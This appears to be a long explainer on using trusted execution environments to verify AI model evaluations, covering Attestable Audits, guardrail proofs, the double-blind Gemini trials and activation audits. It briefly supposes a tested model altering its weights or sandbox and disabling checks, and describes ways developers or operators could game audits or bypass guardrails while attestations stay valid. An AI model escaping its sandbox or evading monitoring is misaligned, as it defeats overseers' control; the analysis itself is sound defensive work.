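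An honest owner, such as a cloud company, can also respond to a suspected intrusion by resetting the server to its factory state and endorsing it again. Under Intel's endorsement scheme, the reset gives the server a new identity and invalidates statements about the old one. Forgeries made with the old key then fail, but only if customers check for current endorsements. This does not protect against a dishonest owner, who would have no reason to reset the machine and could extract the new key in the same way as the old one.

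Revocation is least useful against DDRop. Removing the interposer ends the attack, but the reports the machine signed while it was attached remain valid, and nothing in them shows which are false.

### Repairing the encryption

Intel already offers a partial fix, the memory mode with authentication codes, on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 models, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode would have prevented DDRop's takeover of another customer's VM, because data written under one VM's key fail the check when the processor reads them under another's. It does not stop attackers from forging the launch measurement of a VM they own. An evaluator who rents a cloud server therefore has reason to ask for this mode, but it helps little when the server's owner is the one being tested.

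A full fix requires memory encryption with freshness, which requires new chips. The main obstacle is the memory overhead. In early SGX, programs could use about 94 MB out of 128 MB. A 512 GB server that gave up the same share would lose about 136 GB. A better design might use much less, and Chuang and colleagues call for research on how to protect large memories without giving up these guarantees.

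An AI evaluation might not need full protection for all of its memory. If the developer owns the server, it already has the weights, so they need not be hidden from the host, and they do not change during a test. Freshness matters most for the scoring program's working data, its signing key and the records that the attestation relies on, which together take up little memory. A processor that fully protected a few gigabytes and used ordinary encryption for the rest could keep the overhead small. The weights would still need a check against tampering, but a fixed hash can provide that without counters. Neither Intel nor AMD has announced such a processor.

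Other groups want to replace the vendors' hardware. The Trustless TEE Initiative, which the Ritual essay describes, is working towards openly designed chips that outsiders can inspect. One of its projects would regenerate a signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon whenever the chip needs it, so that probing the chip tends to destroy the key. That project alone is due to take four years. It also wouldn't protect the memory bus, where an attack exposed Secret Network's master key without stealing Intel's key.

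Until better hardware arrives, an evaluator can run the same test with two operators who have no reason to cooperate. To falsify the result unnoticed, someone would then have to tamper with both machines in the same way. However, according to the essay, each additional operator that holds a secret is another place from which it can leak. A second run puts the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions on one more machine that somebody could open.

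## Attestable Audits: a safety benchmark run inside a TEE

In June 2025, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published *Attestable Audits*, which describes a prototype that runs benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule) inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The developer cannot easily fit an interposer to the server, because it is in somebody else's guarded data centre. The developer keeps its weights secret from the auditor, who keeps the test secret from the developer. People who later use the model can check that it is the one that earned the published score.

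### Six goals

Schnabl and colleagues call an evaluation an audit, and set six goals for it:

| Goal | What it requires | How the design meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the model's weights and code | Hashes of both |
| Audit verifiability | The score comes from an approved version of the test | A hash of the test code and prompts |
| Confidentiality | Neither the weights nor the test leaks | Each party encrypts its files to a key held only in the TEE |
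| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect whatever is not secret | A public program image, build scripts and a transparency log |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session remains for the next | A fresh TEE with empty memory for each session |
| Output verifiability | A user can tell that a reply came from the audited model | A signed attestation with each reply |

The test is secret, so the auditor and a regulator agree on it beforehand, and the public has to trust that the regulator has read the questions.

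### From upload to a checked reply

"Attestable Audits" describes three protocols that begin in the same way. A TEE starts from a public program image and publishes an attestation that covers a new public key. Anyone uploading a file checks the attestation, encrypts the file with a new secret key, and encrypts that secret key with the TEE's public key. Suppose a developer's full model has the hash 4F2A, a smaller version has the hash 91C7, and the auditor's test has the hash D03B (real hashes are far longer).

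The first protocol, which is optional, quantises the model, rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The developer uploads the full model, and the TEE decrypts it, makes the smaller version and hashes both. It returns the smaller model, encrypted with the developer's secret key. It also publishes an attestation in the transparency log. The attestation binds the two hashes, 4F2A and 91C7, so outsiders know that one model is a quantised version of the other without seeing either.

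The second protocol runs the audit. The developer sends the smaller model to a new TEE, and the auditor sends the test code and prompts, all encrypted. The TEE runs them together in a sandbox, and the test code returns a single score, say 2.4% toxic replies. The TEE then publishes an attestation that binds 91C7 and D03B to that score.

The third protocol serves users. Another TEE downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own opening attestation. The developer uploads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash is not the attested one. A user encrypts a prompt to the TEE, which runs the model and returns the reply, also encrypted, with a new attestation. Leaving out the launch measurements, the TEEs have now signed these statements:

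```
preparation:  sign(4F2A, 91C7)
audit:        sign(91C7, D03B, 2.4%)
reply:        sign(91C7, prompt, reply, 2.4%)
```

The user, or an app acting for the user, can check the reply as follows:

1. Verify the signature, and compare the launch measurement with that of the published serving program.
2. Check that the prompt and reply in the attestation are the ones sent and received.
3. Look up 91C7 in the log and find the audit attestation with that hash and the same score.
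4. Check that the audit attestation came from the published audit program, and that the regulator approved the test D03B.

A user who gets a harmful reply can show the attestation to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The published protocols omit some details that a real service would need, including protection against replayed messages. The audit protocol's pseudocode also differs from the text. In the pseudocode, the TEE signs the two hashes but publishes the score separately, while in the text, the attestation also covers the score. An implementation has to follow the text, because otherwise whoever relays the score could change 24% to 2.4% and the signature would still be valid.

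System prompts are another weak point. In the experiment, the test supplied its own system prompt, such as an instruction to be a helpful assistant, but the serving program might add a different one. The reply's attestation covers that added prompt only if the prompt is part of the measured program image.

Serving every user this way would also be slow to start. Copying the model into the TEE took up to two minutes in the prototype, and each session needs a fresh TEE, so an operator would have to keep spare TEEs with the model already loaded. Parts of such a service already exist commercially. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model, its software and its system prompt are approved. The missing part is an audit result for the approved model.

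### Speed, price and accuracy

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, quantised to four bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions. XSum tests summarisation, and a program compares the model's summaries with reference summaries. ToxicChat, the only one of the three that measures safety in the ordinary sense, contains messages from real users, and a separate classifier labels the model's replies as toxic or not.

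Attestable Audits ran the benchmarks in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. Despite the name, a Nitro Enclave is a whole virtual machine. For comparison, the paper also ran them on the same type of processor without a TEE, once with the same number of cores and once at the same price, and on an NVIDIA L40S GPU without confidential computing.

| | Nitro, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
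|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The introduction and conclusion of the paper put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU. The prices in the table give a different result:

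```
Nitro / no TEE, 4 cores:   5.80 / 2.61 =  2.2
Nitro / no TEE, 8 cores:   5.80 / 3.01 =  1.9
No TEE, 4 cores / GPU:     2.61 / 0.12 = 21.8
Nitro / GPU:               5.80 / 0.12 = 48.3
```

The figure of 21.7 therefore appears to compare an ordinary processor with a GPU. The paper's "100×" slowdown fits the same pair, since 202 divided by 2.04 is 99. The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was about 110 times slower.

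Little of this gap comes from the TEE. With the same number of cores, the model ran only about 10% slower inside it. The price doubled because a Nitro Enclave takes its cores and memory from a parent machine, so the researchers had to rent eight cores to use four. *An Analysis of AWS Nitro Enclaves for Database Workloads* (Lutsch, Franck and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no slowdown for a database that worked entirely in the enclave's memory. Throughput fell by up to 92.5% when the database's users were outside the enclave, because all traffic passes through a slow connection to the parent machine. An audit uses that connection heavily only once, to load the model.

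Short benchmarks are cheap enough to run in such an enclave, but it is too slow for long ones. A test in which an AI agent writes ten million tokens would take about 63 days on one enclave, compared with 14 hours on the GPU.

MMLU accuracy also varied across the three columns with four-bit weights, from 48.6% to 52.6%, even though the model and the listed seed, the number that starts the random choice of words, were the same. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the variation to random sampling. If the pass mark were 50%, the model would have passed twice and failed once. The prototype also skipped prompts that were too long for its settings, so an attested score should include the number of prompts the model answered.

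### How Nitro differs from the chip makers' TEEs

Nitro supports the protocols because its attestation contains the same basic information as Intel's or AMD's. *Cryptographic attestation*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes hashes of the whole program image, the kernel and start-up files, and the application. If someone starts an enclave in debug mode, these values are all zero, so a verifier can easily reject it. The attestation can also hold a challenge, a public key and data from the program. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* limits each of those fields to 1,024 bytes, or about 250 tokens of English text, so a program has to sign hashes of long prompts and replies.

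SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to protect against a hostile hypervisor, whereas Nitro relies on Amazon's hypervisor to enforce the isolation and produce the attestation, which Amazon's own certificates authenticate. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a later paper with a similar title, therefore distinguishes Nitro from TEEs proper. Lutsch and colleagues note that Amazon could in theory install a modified hypervisor and copy an enclave's memory. AWS states that its operators have no mechanism for accessing customers' machines, but an attestation produced by Amazon's hypervisor cannot independently confirm that.

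Schnabl and colleagues also rely on "full-memory encryption" to keep out attackers with physical access, but their prototype probably had none. It ran on Amazon's M5 machines, which use Intel's Skylake or Cascade Lake processors, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 M5 Instances*. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists memory encryption for Intel machines only from the next generation, Ice Lake, onwards. Anyone able to probe the server's memory could presumably have read the weights and the test prompts. Moving to a newer machine would add encryption but would not protect against Amazon's hypervisor.

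Trusting Amazon may still be acceptable for an audit, because the developer cannot open the server. The arrangement would fail if Amazon were the developer under test, because Amazon would then be vouching for its own score.

The sandbox inside the enclave is harder to rely on. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers to treat an enclave as a single trust zone and to assume that if one component is compromised, all of them are. Private test code that escaped the sandbox could falsify the hashes or the score before they were signed. The model poses less risk if the code that runs it is public and part of the measured image, because the developer then supplies only weights.

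Trail of Bits also warns that an enclave may share part of the processor's cache with its parent machine. Whoever rents that machine might learn something about the secret prompts from patterns of cache use, although the firm considers it debatable whether such an attack is practical.

### Does a quantised model's score apply to the full model?

Schnabl and colleagues quantised the model because the enclave had too little memory. They suggest that a developer could keep serving the full model and present the audit of the quantised one as a valid approximation. The preparation protocol proves that the quantised model came from the full one, but it doesn't prove that the two behave alike. The evidence on whether they do differs between the benchmarks.

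On MMLU, the quantised model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%, but the comparison may be unfair. About one in ten of the quantised model's answers was in the wrong format, and its accuracy without those was 57.4%. The paper also gives an unexplained figure of 54.6% for the full model. If that figure includes badly formatted answers and 58.9% excludes them, the gap between the models is about three points with those answers and less than two without them.

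A second experiment, outside the TEE, compared versions with two, four and eight bits per weight. The four-bit model was 56.2% accurate on correctly formatted answers, close to the eight-bit model's 57.5%, and their summaries were about equally good. So four bits seem to preserve ability reasonably well, though the experiment did not include the full 16-bit model.

The safety result is weak because it rests on so few toxic replies. The quantised model gave 12 in 500 (2.4%) and the full model gave 13 in 500 (2.6%). The true rates could therefore differ by about two percentage points in either direction, which is almost as large as the rates themselves. Narrowing that margin to half a point would have required about 7,500 prompts for each model.

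Even if both models failed at the same rate, they might fail on different prompts. The quantised model might refuse every request about weapons but fail on insults, while the full model did the reverse. A dishonest developer also knows the rounding method in advance, and could try to train a full model whose bad behaviour disappears when the weights are rounded. The attestation would then be accurate, but the score would be misleading about the full model.

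The developer can avoid the problem by serving the quantised model, since the score then applies to the exact weights that users get. If it wants to serve the full model, an auditor should test that model instead.

### Moving to a confidential GPU

A GPU with confidential computing can run the full Llama model, which fits easily on one H100. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to have an overhead "as small as 5×", but later studies of confidential GPUs measured much smaller slowdowns. They also noted that confidential computing did not support several GPUs at once, which NVIDIA has since added.

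With this change, the auditor no longer has to trust the cloud company's hypervisor, but does have to trust the processor's maker and NVIDIA. A developer can also run a TDX or SEV-SNP server in its own building, so an auditor who leaves Amazon's cloud should still insist on an independent data centre.

Schnabl and colleagues also propose running the same audit on several kinds of TEE, although a flaw in any one of them could then leak the weights or the test.

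### Audits with more steps and more parties

The three protocols fit one arrangement of developer, auditor and user. If a second auditor joins, or the developer fine-tunes the model between two tests, someone has to work out again which attestations must match. *Cove*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a general framework that treats each attested computation as a building block. Several parties can combine these blocks into longer procedures without designing a new chain of trust each time.

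Cove's designers describe three uses: serving a model with attested capabilities, running a confidential benchmark, and letting two parties verify capabilities between themselves. They demonstrated the benchmark end to end on Intel TDX. Their software uses dstack, which *Dstack* (2025) describes as a way to move packaged programs between TEEs while keeping their security guarantees. A common framework saves work and gives reviewers one set of code to study, but a bug in it could affect every audit built on it.

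Imamura deals with the case where the developer keeps the program's code secret. An attestable build produces a statement linking the hash of the source code to the finished program. A second TEE runs security tools on the same source code and signs a statement of their findings. If both statements contain the same source hash and the running TEE contains the matching program, a verifier knows that the findings apply to that program. Imamura's prototype ran a security scanner for Python code inside SGX.

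Imamura advises those who rely on the results to specify the audit settings they require, to limit selective publication. This prevents a developer from choosing an easy test, but the developer could still repeat a required test until the model passes, so the auditor needs a record of every attempt.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

The proof-of-guardrail system that Jin and colleagues published in March 2026 applies to the reply a user receives, whereas an audit score describes how a model behaved on past prompts. The measured program in the Nitro Enclave contains a public guardrail and a wrapper around it. The developer then loads a private AI agent, and the wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail. The enclave signs a hash of the user's message and the reply.

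The researchers tested the system with the open-source agent OpenClaw and two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 looks for unsafe content, and Loki checks facts by searching the web.

| Task | Without a TEE | In Nitro | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Reply to a ToxicChat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Reply to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

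The paper gives an average overhead of 34%, although the four rows average 30%. Response times varied widely between requests, so the exact percentages matter little. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as the one the agent would otherwise need, but still only 19 cents an hour.

The proof covers only the public program that ran inside the enclave. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside it, and so did Llama Guard 3, which the program called through a commercial service. The attestation shows that the program requested a verdict from that service, but a user still has to trust the service to have run the right model.

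In a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, the signed data also left out the user's question. An operator could presumably take a harmless reply signed for one question and present it as the answer to another. The version that signs both the question and the reply prevents this.

An operator who knows how to get around the public guardrail can also do so while the attestation remains genuine. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof alongside false advice. The operator's agent is a second weakness because it loads after launch, so the launch measurement does not cover it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail altogether. The researchers suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts, with no executable code.

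They also advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers good practice. An audit with secret prompts could help decide which guardrails qualify, because the operator could not prepare for those prompts in advance. If the audit tested the model and the guardrail together, users would also learn how often harmful replies get past both.

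## Joint evaluations where developer and evaluator each keep secrets

The Cambridge prototype could hide a model from its auditor and a test from the developer, but its experiments used a public model and public benchmarks. Other groups have tried the idea between real organisations, beginning with a pilot in 2024. In August 2026, Google announced a trial in which both the model and the test questions were secret.

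*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a tension between an outside evaluator's need for access and a developer's wish to keep its weights private. Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions private, because a developer that receives them may include them in the training data for its next model, even by accident.

### One machine, two users

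A TEE protects a machine's users from its operator. In a joint evaluation, the developer and evaluator also need protection from each other, which the hardware doesn't provide. The developer's weights and the evaluator's questions are in the same protected memory, and the running program can read both. If the program copied the questions and sent them to the developer, attestation would still succeed, because the attestation report would correctly identify the program.

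Computer scientists often explain the remedy with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, prints the name of the richer person, deletes everything and stops. Each reads the code, checks that the launch measurement matches it, and only then sends a number. If they didn't read the code, they would learn nothing useful from the launch measurement.

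*Auditor in a box* describes a design in which a language model inside a TEE examines private data for an auditor. It calls such an agreed program a plan. The plan fixes the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. Both parties sign it before they send any data, and neither can change it alone afterwards. The essay compares negotiating the plan to drafting a contract, where one side writes and the other edits until both agree. But an evaluation program is much longer than the millionaires' program, and each side may regard part of its code as a trade secret.

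### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on other organisations' private data, tested this kind of approval with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The test, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, ran on an H100 GPU and an AMD processor with SEV-SNP in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

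Each organisation set up a server running PySyft, OpenMined's software, to hold its asset and a mock version with invented contents in the same format. It is hard to write working code for data that one cannot see, so a researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mocks. The researcher then submitted the code with rules about its inputs, outputs and execution. Staff at both organisations reviewed and signed the code and the rules. The servers then sent the real assets to the TEE over encrypted channels. The TEE ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

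The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the remaining 96% of the time preparing and approving the computation.

That percentage would be different in a real evaluation, because the pilot ran a small model on only five rows, which takes almost no time. The 27 minutes of human work are more informative. A real evaluation would probably need at least that long, because in the pilot everyone was on the same call and nobody had anything to lose if a reviewer missed a line. The team also wanted to assess how long each organisation needed to get internal permission for the pilot, but it gives no figure. Permission probably took much longer than the call.

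Participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They asked for something like a web browser's lock icon, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing the certificates. Such an icon would save time but also move trust from the reviewers to whoever decides when to display it.

The pilot left one secret unprotected, the model's architecture, which the researcher who wrote the code could see in full. This was harmless with GPT-2, but Trask and colleagues considered it vital to hide parts of a commercial model's architecture from outside researchers.

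### Gemini and the unreleased prompts

In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined covering evaluations in which data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). Five months later, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a proprietary model in this way.

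OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names two evaluators. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts, designed to draw out harmful content in a Singaporean context.

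The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, so the model was more than a year old at the time of the announcement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* describes a later generation of the same line. The secrets were real, but Google risked less than it would have with its newest and largest model.

*Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), describes the machine as a confidential VM on Google's cloud with Intel TDX and one H100. The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

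The report sets out seven steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together and gather the model, the prompts and their code.
2. One of them rents and starts the machine.
3. Each asks the machine for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions.
5. Each uploads its code and its secret asset.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
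7. The machine runs the code and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

In the sixth step, unlike in the 2024 pilot, each side may hide parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden code calls only functions on an agreed list. The listed functions are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none can use the network. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code computes, but can be fairly confident that it won't send the questions anywhere.

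However, the tool limits only where data can go. Hidden arithmetic could still make the model more cautious than the public version while calling only functions on the list.

In practice, the Gemini trial did not meet the design's own standard in three respects:

| | The design | The Gemini trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code | Each side can read the other's code, and the tool checks any hidden parts | Some of Google's code for running the model was neither open to review nor limited to listed functions |
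| Linking hashes to source code | Anyone can rebuild the software and get the same hash | Google publishes its operating system's source code and expected hashes, but outsiders cannot reproduce the builds because they require private signing keys |
| Checking attestation | Each side checks the report itself, without a central service | Google's services signed and verified the report |

Trask and colleagues disclose all three differences. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work for the project, and AVERI accepted the arrangement after learning of this. An evaluator who reads only the design description would expect stronger protection than AVERI received.

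The report gives no scores for either test and no speed measurements. Its figure of less than 5% for the performance overhead of confidential computing comes from an earlier NVIDIA article. The trial shows that a large company's lawyers, security staff and engineers can agree to such a test, but it provides no new information about Gemini's safety.

### What each side still had to trust

An operator with physical access can defeat TDX without Intel's help, so Trask and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the TEE's guarantees. They also assume that the cloud company is a neutral party, but here it was the developer under test.

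AVERI and the Singapore institute had to rely on Google for nearly everything except the processor and the GPU. Google supplied the weights, the hidden code and the operating system, and it judged whether the attestation report was valid. Its staff also controlled the building. Google could probably have obtained the prompts if it had tried, for example by adding a few lines to the hidden code.

Even so, this arrangement protects the prompts much better than the usual one. Evaluators normally send prompts through the developer's public interface, which delivers them to the developer's servers as readable text. The developer may promise not to store them, but a wrong logging setting or an engineer unaware of the promise can still cause them to be stored. In the Gemini trial, a leak would probably have required someone to deliberately alter the software or attack the server. Google had little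 to gain from doing so and would have been seriously embarrassed if anyone had found out. The arrangement therefore protects well against accidental leaks but much less well against deliberate ones.

Google had to trust that the evaluators' code and PySyft would not put its weights into the output. It also had to trust Intel and NVIDIA, but the weights never left its own cloud.

Evaluators could ask for a machine in another company's cloud. Google's staff would then have no physical access to the prompts, but the other company's staff would have access to a server that held Google's weights. Large AI developers often compete with the largest cloud companies, so a developer might well refuse. A machine in a smaller company's cloud, or one guarded by a government institute, might suit both sides better.

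The design gives the party that starts the machine one special power, the ability to switch it off, so the evaluator still needs a record of every run.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could help with tests of very capable models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its own weights, its sandbox or the program testing it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. But a launch measurement does not register later changes, and a model that had broken out of its sandbox might be able to disable any checks made during the run.

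### What may leave the machine

Approving the code also means approving its output, because secrets leak most easily through the output. A diagram in the Gemini report shows only overall results going to the evaluator, but according to the text, AVERI decrypted the model's replies and its staff graded them. OpenMined confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

Because AVERI graded the replies outside the machine, attestation could not cover the score. The hardware could sign a statement about which program produced the replies, but anyone relying on a published score would also have to trust AVERI's grading. In the Cambridge prototype, a program marked the answers inside the TEE. Human graders are often better at borderline cases, so an evaluator may have to choose between a more careful human score and an automatic one that the hardware can sign, though it could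 also publish both.

Letting full replies out creates a modest risk for the developer. Suppose a test produces 1,000 replies of two kilobytes each, or two megabytes total. Malicious evaluation code that hid pieces of the weights in those replies would need about 7,500 runs to copy an eight-billion-parameter model of 15 gigabytes. But a description of the model's architecture, or its secret system prompt, would fit in a single reply. The size of the output doesn't protect secrets that small, so the developer's reviewers have to read the evaluator's code.

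*Auditor in a box* proposes a much stricter limit for simple questions. A short, fixed program inside the TEE releases only one bit per run, a yes or no, even if the language model in the TEE misbehaves. The parties also have to limit the number of runs, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

A prototype built for the essay logs each plan and signature. In one example, a company may learn only what share of a user's conversations are about work. The prototype is not yet secure, since anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data.

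The same reasoning applies to the evaluator's secrets. A score on a 1,000-question test reveals at most about ten bits of information, which is far too little to reconstruct the questions. But a developer that receives scores for many versions of its model can keep the changes that raise the score, and over time fit its models to a test it has never seen.

### Reading a model's internal activations

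Some audits require access to a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, as well as its replies. An auditor who can read the activations may find things that the replies don't reveal, such as a sign that the model recognises that it is being tested. Developers seldom allow this access. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, attribute this mainly to the risk that weights or architecture will leak, and note that even the size of the weights can be sensitive.

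Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, designed a system for such audits. An auditor can record activations, change them to see how the model's behaviour shifts, measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and see which sections of the model handle each word. Access controls restrict and monitor what the auditor takes away.

The think tank used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, to test whether this was practical. The test ran on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode, on a platform owned by Tinfoil, the company where McCann-Sayles and Verma work. Because the model's weights are public, no developer had to entrust its secrets to the system. The test measured speed and feasibility, but not whether a company would agree to such an audit.

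The hardware also limited what the test could protect. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, while the full model at two bytes per parameter needs 1,488, so the test must have used a compressed version. Confidential mode also leaves the traffic between H200s unencrypted.

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential computing made the audit 33% to 38% slower. They break the figure down as follows:

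| Set-up | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Added time | Added time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions, no auditing tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Separate instructions, no auditing tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Separate instructions, with auditing tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The post lists the results for GLM-5.1 separately from the timings, so the timings appear to come from another model, which the post doesn't name. If so, the advertised range combines two models, and the figure for GLM-5.1 is 33.4%.

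Most of the delay comes from the processor sending each instruction to the GPU separately. A model needs hundreds of instructions to write one token. vLLM, the program that ran the model, normally records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. The auditing tool, vllm-lens from the UK AI Security Institute, inserts Python code that copies out the activations as each layer runs. A replay runs entirely on the GPU and skips this code, so the tool has to turn off the recordings.

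The earlier measurements on a newer GPU suggest that confidential mode delays each of these instructions by about 12 microseconds. With 500 separate instructions per token, the delay adds up to about six milliseconds per token, while a replayed recording incurs it only once.

The middle row of the table shows that confidential mode already added 33.1% with recordings off and no auditing tool. The tool raised this to 38.3%, so copying the activations accounted for only about five percentage points.

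These percentages leave out a larger slowdown. With the recordings turned off, the model took about 3.6 times as long to run even without confidential mode (1.589 seconds against 0.445). An audit in confidential mode took 4.9 times as long as ordinary use without it. Anyone planning such an audit would need to allow for the full 4.9-fold slowdown, although most of it comes from turning off the recordings, not from the TEE.

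Better software could remove much of the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest that vLLM could send separate instructions only for the layers the auditor wants to read, and replay recorded instructions for the rest. Nobody had built this when they wrote. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in the technology, but its explanation agrees with independent studies of confidential GPUs, and a vendor has little reason to invent a 33% slowdown.

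Activations are much harder to release safely than text. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each produces 6,000 numbers of two bytes for every token. That comes to almost a megabyte per token, while the text of the token takes up about four bytes. The numbers can also reveal the weights. Much of a language model consists of steps that multiply a list of inputs X by a table of weights W to produce outputs Y:

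Y = WX

If a step takes 6,000 inputs, an auditor could record its inputs and outputs for 6,000 sufficiently varied tokens and arrange them side by side as square tables. The weights then follow from ordinary algebra, apart from rounding errors:

W = YX⁻¹

The auditor's program should therefore analyse the activations inside the TEE and release only the finding, such as the share of replies in which the model seemed to recognise a test. This makes the code harder to review, because the developer has to check a program that is allowed to read everything inside the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) treats confidentiality agreements and other contracts as safeguards to use alongside technical protections. Contracts can deter an auditor from exploiting anything the reviewers miss.

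### What a secret test can and cannot prove

Contamination is common enough to justify the effort. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. A 2026 study by Schaeffer and others found that contamination inflates scores, especially in larger models and when more data has leaked. MLCommons keeps some AILuminate prompts hidden so that developers cannot fit their systems to the test.

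A TEE lets the evaluator use secret test prompts without revealing them to the developer. After a test through the developer's public interface, a cautious evaluator would have to treat the prompts as exposed. If they stay secret, the evaluator can give next year's model the same test and compare the results fairly.

Even when a test is secret, a developer could run it on many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The Gemini report mentions a company that tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and published only the top scorer. If 27 equally safe versions each give harmful replies 2% of the time and the secret test has 1,000 prompts, the best version would score about 1.2% by luck alone.

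Secret questions can still be flawed. MLCommons warns that a model that does well on AILuminate is not necessarily safe, and that the test leaves out several important hazards. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so they differ from what real users type. Results also vary with the choice of prompts and with errors in automatic grading. Hiding the questions makes such weaknesses harder to find, because outside researchers cannot look for mistakes. Even within MLCommons, the working groups that defined the hazards did not have broad access to the prompts in the Gemini trial. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing a sample of questions or by releasing questions when they retire them.

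The Gemini trial also did not prove that AVERI tested the model Google serves to the public. Trask and colleagues describe no step that compares the weights in the machine with those behind Google's public service. To prove the match, Google would have to attest the machines that serve its users, as the Cambridge design does.

Until then, an evaluator could send some less valuable prompts to both the tested model and the public one. With randomness turned off, the same model in the same settings should give mostly identical replies. Large differences would show that something had changed. Close agreement would be fairly good evidence that the models were the same, as long as the developer could not tell which prompts were for the comparison.

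*Auditor in a box* explains that attestation of a single machine can prove that a stated process ran, but not that nothing else ran. It suggests giving an independent auditor wide access to a developer's systems so that the auditor can set up automatic checks inside a TEE. The auditor would return periodically to confirm that the checks still apply to the systems the developer really uses.

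## From one attested machine to a whole data centre

Some proposed rules on AI would apply to everything a company or country does with its chips. A treaty might forbid training runs above a certain size, or allow companies to serve only models that have passed agreed tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with such rules when the work uses thousands of AI chips for months. It distinguishes between checking the work an operator declares and checking that the operator does no undeclared work. TEEs are much better suited to checking declared work.

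### Accurate, compliant and complete

Gloria Z gives the example of an operator who declares that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs does nothing but answer users' questions with a few approved models. The operator keeps a log. Each entry states that a server used a certain model to turn a certain input into a certain output, with hashes in place of the private data. A verifier would want to establish three things about the log:

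- **Accuracy:** the server really used that model, and the work took as much computing as the entry claims.
- **Compliance:** the declared work follows the rules, for example by passing every request through a required safety filter.
- **Completeness:** the data centre did nothing else.

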